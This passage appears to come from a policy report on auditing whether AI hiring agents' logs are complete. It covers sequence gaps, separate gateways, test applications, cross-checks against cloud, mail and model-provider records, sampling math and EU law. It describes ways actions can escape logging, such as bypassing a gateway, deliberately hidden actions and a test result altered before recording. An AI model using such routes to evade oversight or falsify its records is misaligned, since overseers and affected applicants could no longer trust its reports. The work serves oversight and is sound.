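### Sequence numbers and "still running" entries

The easiest check is to number the entries and look for gaps. If a log goes from 5,108 to 5,110, one entry is missing. The part of the tool that takes the action should assign each number, before the entry reaches the logger. If the logger assigns the numbers, it can fail for an hour and then resume from the last number, leaving no gap.

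Numbering entries doesn't reveal a loss at the end of a log, because no later entry exposes the gap. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) crashed the database of a system that decides whether agents may use their tools, in order to cause such losses. When the database was set to confirm entries before they were safely on disk, five test runs lost seven decisions that the agent's side had already received. The system kept its decisions in a hash chain, and every chain still passed its check.

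Gaps in the numbering also can't reveal actions that never received a number. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used simulations to test a method that estimates the true total of actions from those gaps. The estimated range contained the true total in 94% of trials when the logs lost entries one at a time, but in 0.2% when 5% of the actions bypassed the numbering point.

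A tool can also write an entry every minute to show that it is running. ISO/IEC's draft gives periodic health checks as an example of scheduled logging. If these entries stop between 14:00 and 15:00, either the tool or its logger was down. A ranking saved in the employer's database at 14:20 would show that the tool was running but not logging. But regular entries won't reveal missing events if the logger is running and skips only one kind of event, as happened with SWE-agent.

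### Logging outside the agent

An agent's own software can record only what its developers programmed it to record. A separate logger can sit at a point every action must pass through, such as a gateway that forwards the agent's tool calls. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares the agent's own log to an aircraft crew's logbook, and contrasts it with a flight recorder that the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens.

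Dai and colleagues tested a second record of this kind. It contained every message between the agent's software and the model, every process the software started and every file it changed. They removed, changed or added one item in each of 66 copies of agents' records, then compared the copies with the second record under rules they had fixed beforehand. The comparison found 64 of the 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. AI models that could read only the agent's record did much worse.

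It helped to record both the messages the agent's software sent to the model and what the computer did. In another experiment, the researchers changed the result of a failed software test to a pass before it reached either the model or the agent's record, so the messages to the model also contained the false result. The record of the computer's processes still held the original failure code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

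A gateway doesn't have to slow an agent much. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one gateway typically added 8.3 milliseconds per tool call, while a language model may take 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

The gateway can also fail, so Shaw's system saves each decision before answering the agent and doesn't answer if it can't save. Shaw tested it with 13 kinds of fault in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, and every decision that reached the agent's side was in the log. The log also contained 287 decisions that never reached the agent's side, so an "allowed" entry doesn't prove that the action took place. On a laptop, the system could handle about 58 decisions a second for one customer, which is plenty for a hiring tool.

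This protection depends on the settings. By default, the product Shaw studied lets an action go ahead if no decision arrives, and records this with a "gap marker". An authority should therefore count the gap markers as well as look for missing entries.

Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that a recorder does not capture any action that bypasses its gateway. Dai and colleagues reduced this risk by restricting the agents' network so that the logging point was the only way out. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. An authority could ask an employer for evidence of similar restrictions. Even then, an employer that controls both the agent and the gateway could remove an event from the records of both.

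### Test applications

An auditor who submits a test application knows what should be in the log. Suppose an authority sends 20 fictitious applications to an employer and later requests all the log entries for that week, without revealing which applications were its own. Each fictitious application should have entries for the extracted facts, the score and the rank. If the agent sends an email to a test inbox and the log has no matching entry, the log is incomplete.

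The result covers only the events that the tests trigger, and twenty ordinary CVs may never cause the agent to search the web or fill its disk. The tests should look like real applications, because a firm that could recognise them might log them more carefully. Fictitious applicants take up recruiters' time and could push a real person down the ranking, so the authority should submit only a few and withdraw them quickly.

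### Comparing the log with other firms' records

Financial auditors have long had to check whether a company's books are complete. As Zhao explains, they start from independent documents, such as confirmations from third parties, and look for the matching entries in the books. Similarly, to find unlogged emails, an auditor has to start from the mail company's records and look for each email in the log. Starting from the log would only test whether the logged emails were real.

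Several outside firms may hold something useful about a recruitment agent.

| Outside record | What it could reveal | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud bill | A third server that the log doesn't mention | Which applicants the server ranked |
| Model company's request records | A request with no log entry | What the agent did with the reply |
| Email delivery records | An unlogged message to an applicant | Why the agent sent it |
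| Payment records | The purchase of a background report | Whether the report affected the score |
| Network records | A connection to an unknown server | What the agent sent, if it was encrypted |

These records can be very precise. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model company's copies of 708 calls, and every one matched their second record exactly.

A mismatch between a log and another record can have several causes. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, a mail gateway shows four external emails with attachments from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log shows only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The regulator would need further evidence, such as a record of which program connected to the gateway, before blaming the agent.

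### How many records to check

If the log and the outside records share an identifier, a computer can compare every record. Otherwise someone may have to match them by hand, and using a random sample reduces both the work and the amount of personal data the regulator has to request.

Suppose the mail company's records list 20,000 emails that the agent sent over six months. Let f be the fraction with no matching log entry and n the number the authority checks. Each email it picks has a probability of 1 − f of having an entry, so all n have one with a probability of about (1 − f)^n. The probability of finding at least one gap is therefore:

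`1 − (1 − f)^n`

If 200 of the emails (1%) have no entry, the probability that a sample of 300 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

| Share with no log entry | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 | Sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

As a rule of thumb, a sample of about 3/f gives a 95% chance of finding a gap. The formula assumes that the sample is a small share of the total. A sample of 3,000 emails out of 20,000 is a larger share, so the true chances are slightly higher than those in the table.

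If all 300 emails have entries, the authority has good evidence that fewer than 1% are missing, because a sample of that size would include at least one missing entry more than 95% of the time if the share were larger. But the authority can't conclude that the log is complete. If 20 of the 20,000 emails had no entry, a sample of 300 would miss all of them about three times in four. A single confirmed gap would disprove a claim that the agent logged every email.

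The most important assumption is that the mail company's records are complete. If the agent also sent emails through a second company, they would not be on the list, and the check could not detect whether they were missing from the log, even if all 300 sampled emails matched. The authority must also draw the sample itself, from the whole period, because a sample from one week would miss a logging failure in another. The vendor should hand over the latest root of its log before it learns which emails are in the sample. Finally, the matching has to be reliable. If the mail company records three attempts to deliver one email, two of them could look like unlogged messages.

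For an individual complaint, the authority should look up the applicant's records directly rather than rely on sampling. A random sample of 300 emails from 20,000 has only a 1.5% chance of including a particular one.

### When the outside records have gaps too

Theodoro tested a way to estimate how many actions are missing from every available record. Suppose an agent's log lists 80 actions. The final state of the applicant database and the outbox shows 60 actions, of which 48, or 80%, are also in the log. If the log recorded 80% of all actions, there were 100 in total. The two sources together contain 92 different actions, so about eight are in neither.

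In the main experiment, Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions and, partway through, shut down the programs that forwarded the logs. On average, 6.8% of the actions were missing from every record. The estimated range contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs, and the estimate was typically off by about four actions in a run of more than 300. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, mostly around times when the laptop went to sleep or ran low on battery. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate to 90%, which is too close to the study's 90% threshold to show that the method met it.

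The method works only if the two sources miss actions independently. When Theodoro used only the two activity logs, which had lost entries in the same outages, the range was right in 10 of the 277 runs. In a separate simulation, actions that left no trace in the final state were 20% more likely than others to be missing from the logs. The range was then right only 19% of the time, and nothing in the result showed that there was a problem. A firm that hid particular actions could distort the estimate in the same way, so the method is better suited to accidental losses than to deliberate ones. It also estimates how many actions are missing but can't identify them, so it is little use to a rejected applicant.

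### When several firms run the agents

If the recruitment agent, the scoring agent and the email service belong to three different firms, each request passed between them should appear in two logs, the sender's and the receiver's. If the employer's log has 900 requests for scores and the scoring firm's log has 897, the authority knows that three need explaining. Comparing the logs won't reveal a request missing from both, or what an agent did between handovers.

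The entries for the warehouse job might look like this, with invented values.

| Log | Entry | Time in that log | Task number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Request for a score sent | 10:03:58 | W-318 |
| Scoring firm | Request received | 10:01:12 | W-318 |
| Scoring firm | Score of 38 returned | 10:01:15 | W-318 |
| Email company | Message delivered | 13:20:41 | None |

According to the timestamps, the scoring firm received the request almost three minutes before the employer sent it. One clock was probably wrong. Solozobov notes that agents' timestamps are local and that nobody coordinates their order. The shared task number shows that the entries belong together. The email has no such number, so an investigator would have to match it by address and time.

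Theodoro's simulations suggest that exact identifiers make the estimates more reliable. With them, the estimated range was right about 95% of the time for both office and computer infrastructure tasks. When Theodoro matched records by what each action had done, the range was right 89% of the time for office tasks and 40% for infrastructure tasks, because different actions can have the same effect.

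W3C Trace Context is an existing standard for passing identifiers between services, and *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes to build on it. It also warns that ordinary logs can fail to show which delegated task an action belonged to, so the entries should record who delegated the work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a separate identifier for each running instance.

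An identifier is useful only if the investigator can find out what it refers to. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, gave AI models the saved records of simulated banking agents and asked which earlier record an agent had cited. The agents had cited records by labels such as "in-3". One model was not given the table linking labels to records, but still named a source in 26 of the 28 cases that required the table. It was right in 22 of them, but only by guessing, so its answers were not evidence of what the agent had cited. An authority should therefore request these tables together with the logs.

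Reconstruction is easier when one investigator has all the logs. *Transect* (2026) links files that agents wrote to the agents that later read them. In one evaluation, it found 922 such links across 131 separately logged sessions, including 346 between agents doing delegated work. When the agents belong to different firms, the investigator first has to obtain each firm's logs.

An auditor can recover much less without logs. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text as the agent writes it. An auditor with the key could attribute 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. After the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, the figure fell to 22% to 24%. The method must be set up in advance, and it can show which agent wrote a text but can't show whether an agent changed a database.

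*From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) aims to study whether a shared record would help outsiders reconstruct decisions that cross company boundaries, but notes that signed messages and durable local histories may work as well. For hiring, separate logs with common task numbers seem preferable, because a central log would gather applicants' data from many employers.

### What the law allows now

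An authority can already make many of these comparisons using records from the firms it supervises. It can require the employer to hand over its copies of cloud bills, payment statements and email delivery records. But this evidence passes through the firm under investigation, which could alter it. Inspectors could reduce this risk by watching staff download the records directly from the cloud company.

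Authorities can also test products. The EU's general market surveillance regulation lets them acquire samples under a cover identity, so an authority could buy the hiring tool as an ordinary customer and check its logging. It is less clear whether this power covers sending fictitious applications to an employer.

The AI Act's logging articles don't expressly require numbered entries, regular health checks, a separate gateway or shared task numbers. A harmonised standard could include all of these without a change in the law. Zhao suggests issuing guidance that firms should name a second record-keeper for each type of important action and routinely compare the two records. That would be an easy improvement, since mail and cloud companies often already keep suitable records.

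Getting records directly from those companies is harder. The Act's logging duties don't cover a company that only rents out servers or delivers email, and it isn't clear that the Act obliges such a company to hand records over. The company behind the language model has other duties under the Act, and an authority could try to use its general powers to demand data from it, but the company may already have deleted its records of the requests.

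Legislators could require cloud and tool companies to keep detailed activity records for all their customers for six months. This would make comparisons more reliable, but the companies would have to store far more data about customers who have nothing to do with high-risk AI. A narrower duty to preserve one customer's records when an authority asks seems better. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 2026, already allows authorities to order this in criminal cases. An order would not recover records the company had already deleted, so vendors' contracts with their suppliers would still matter.
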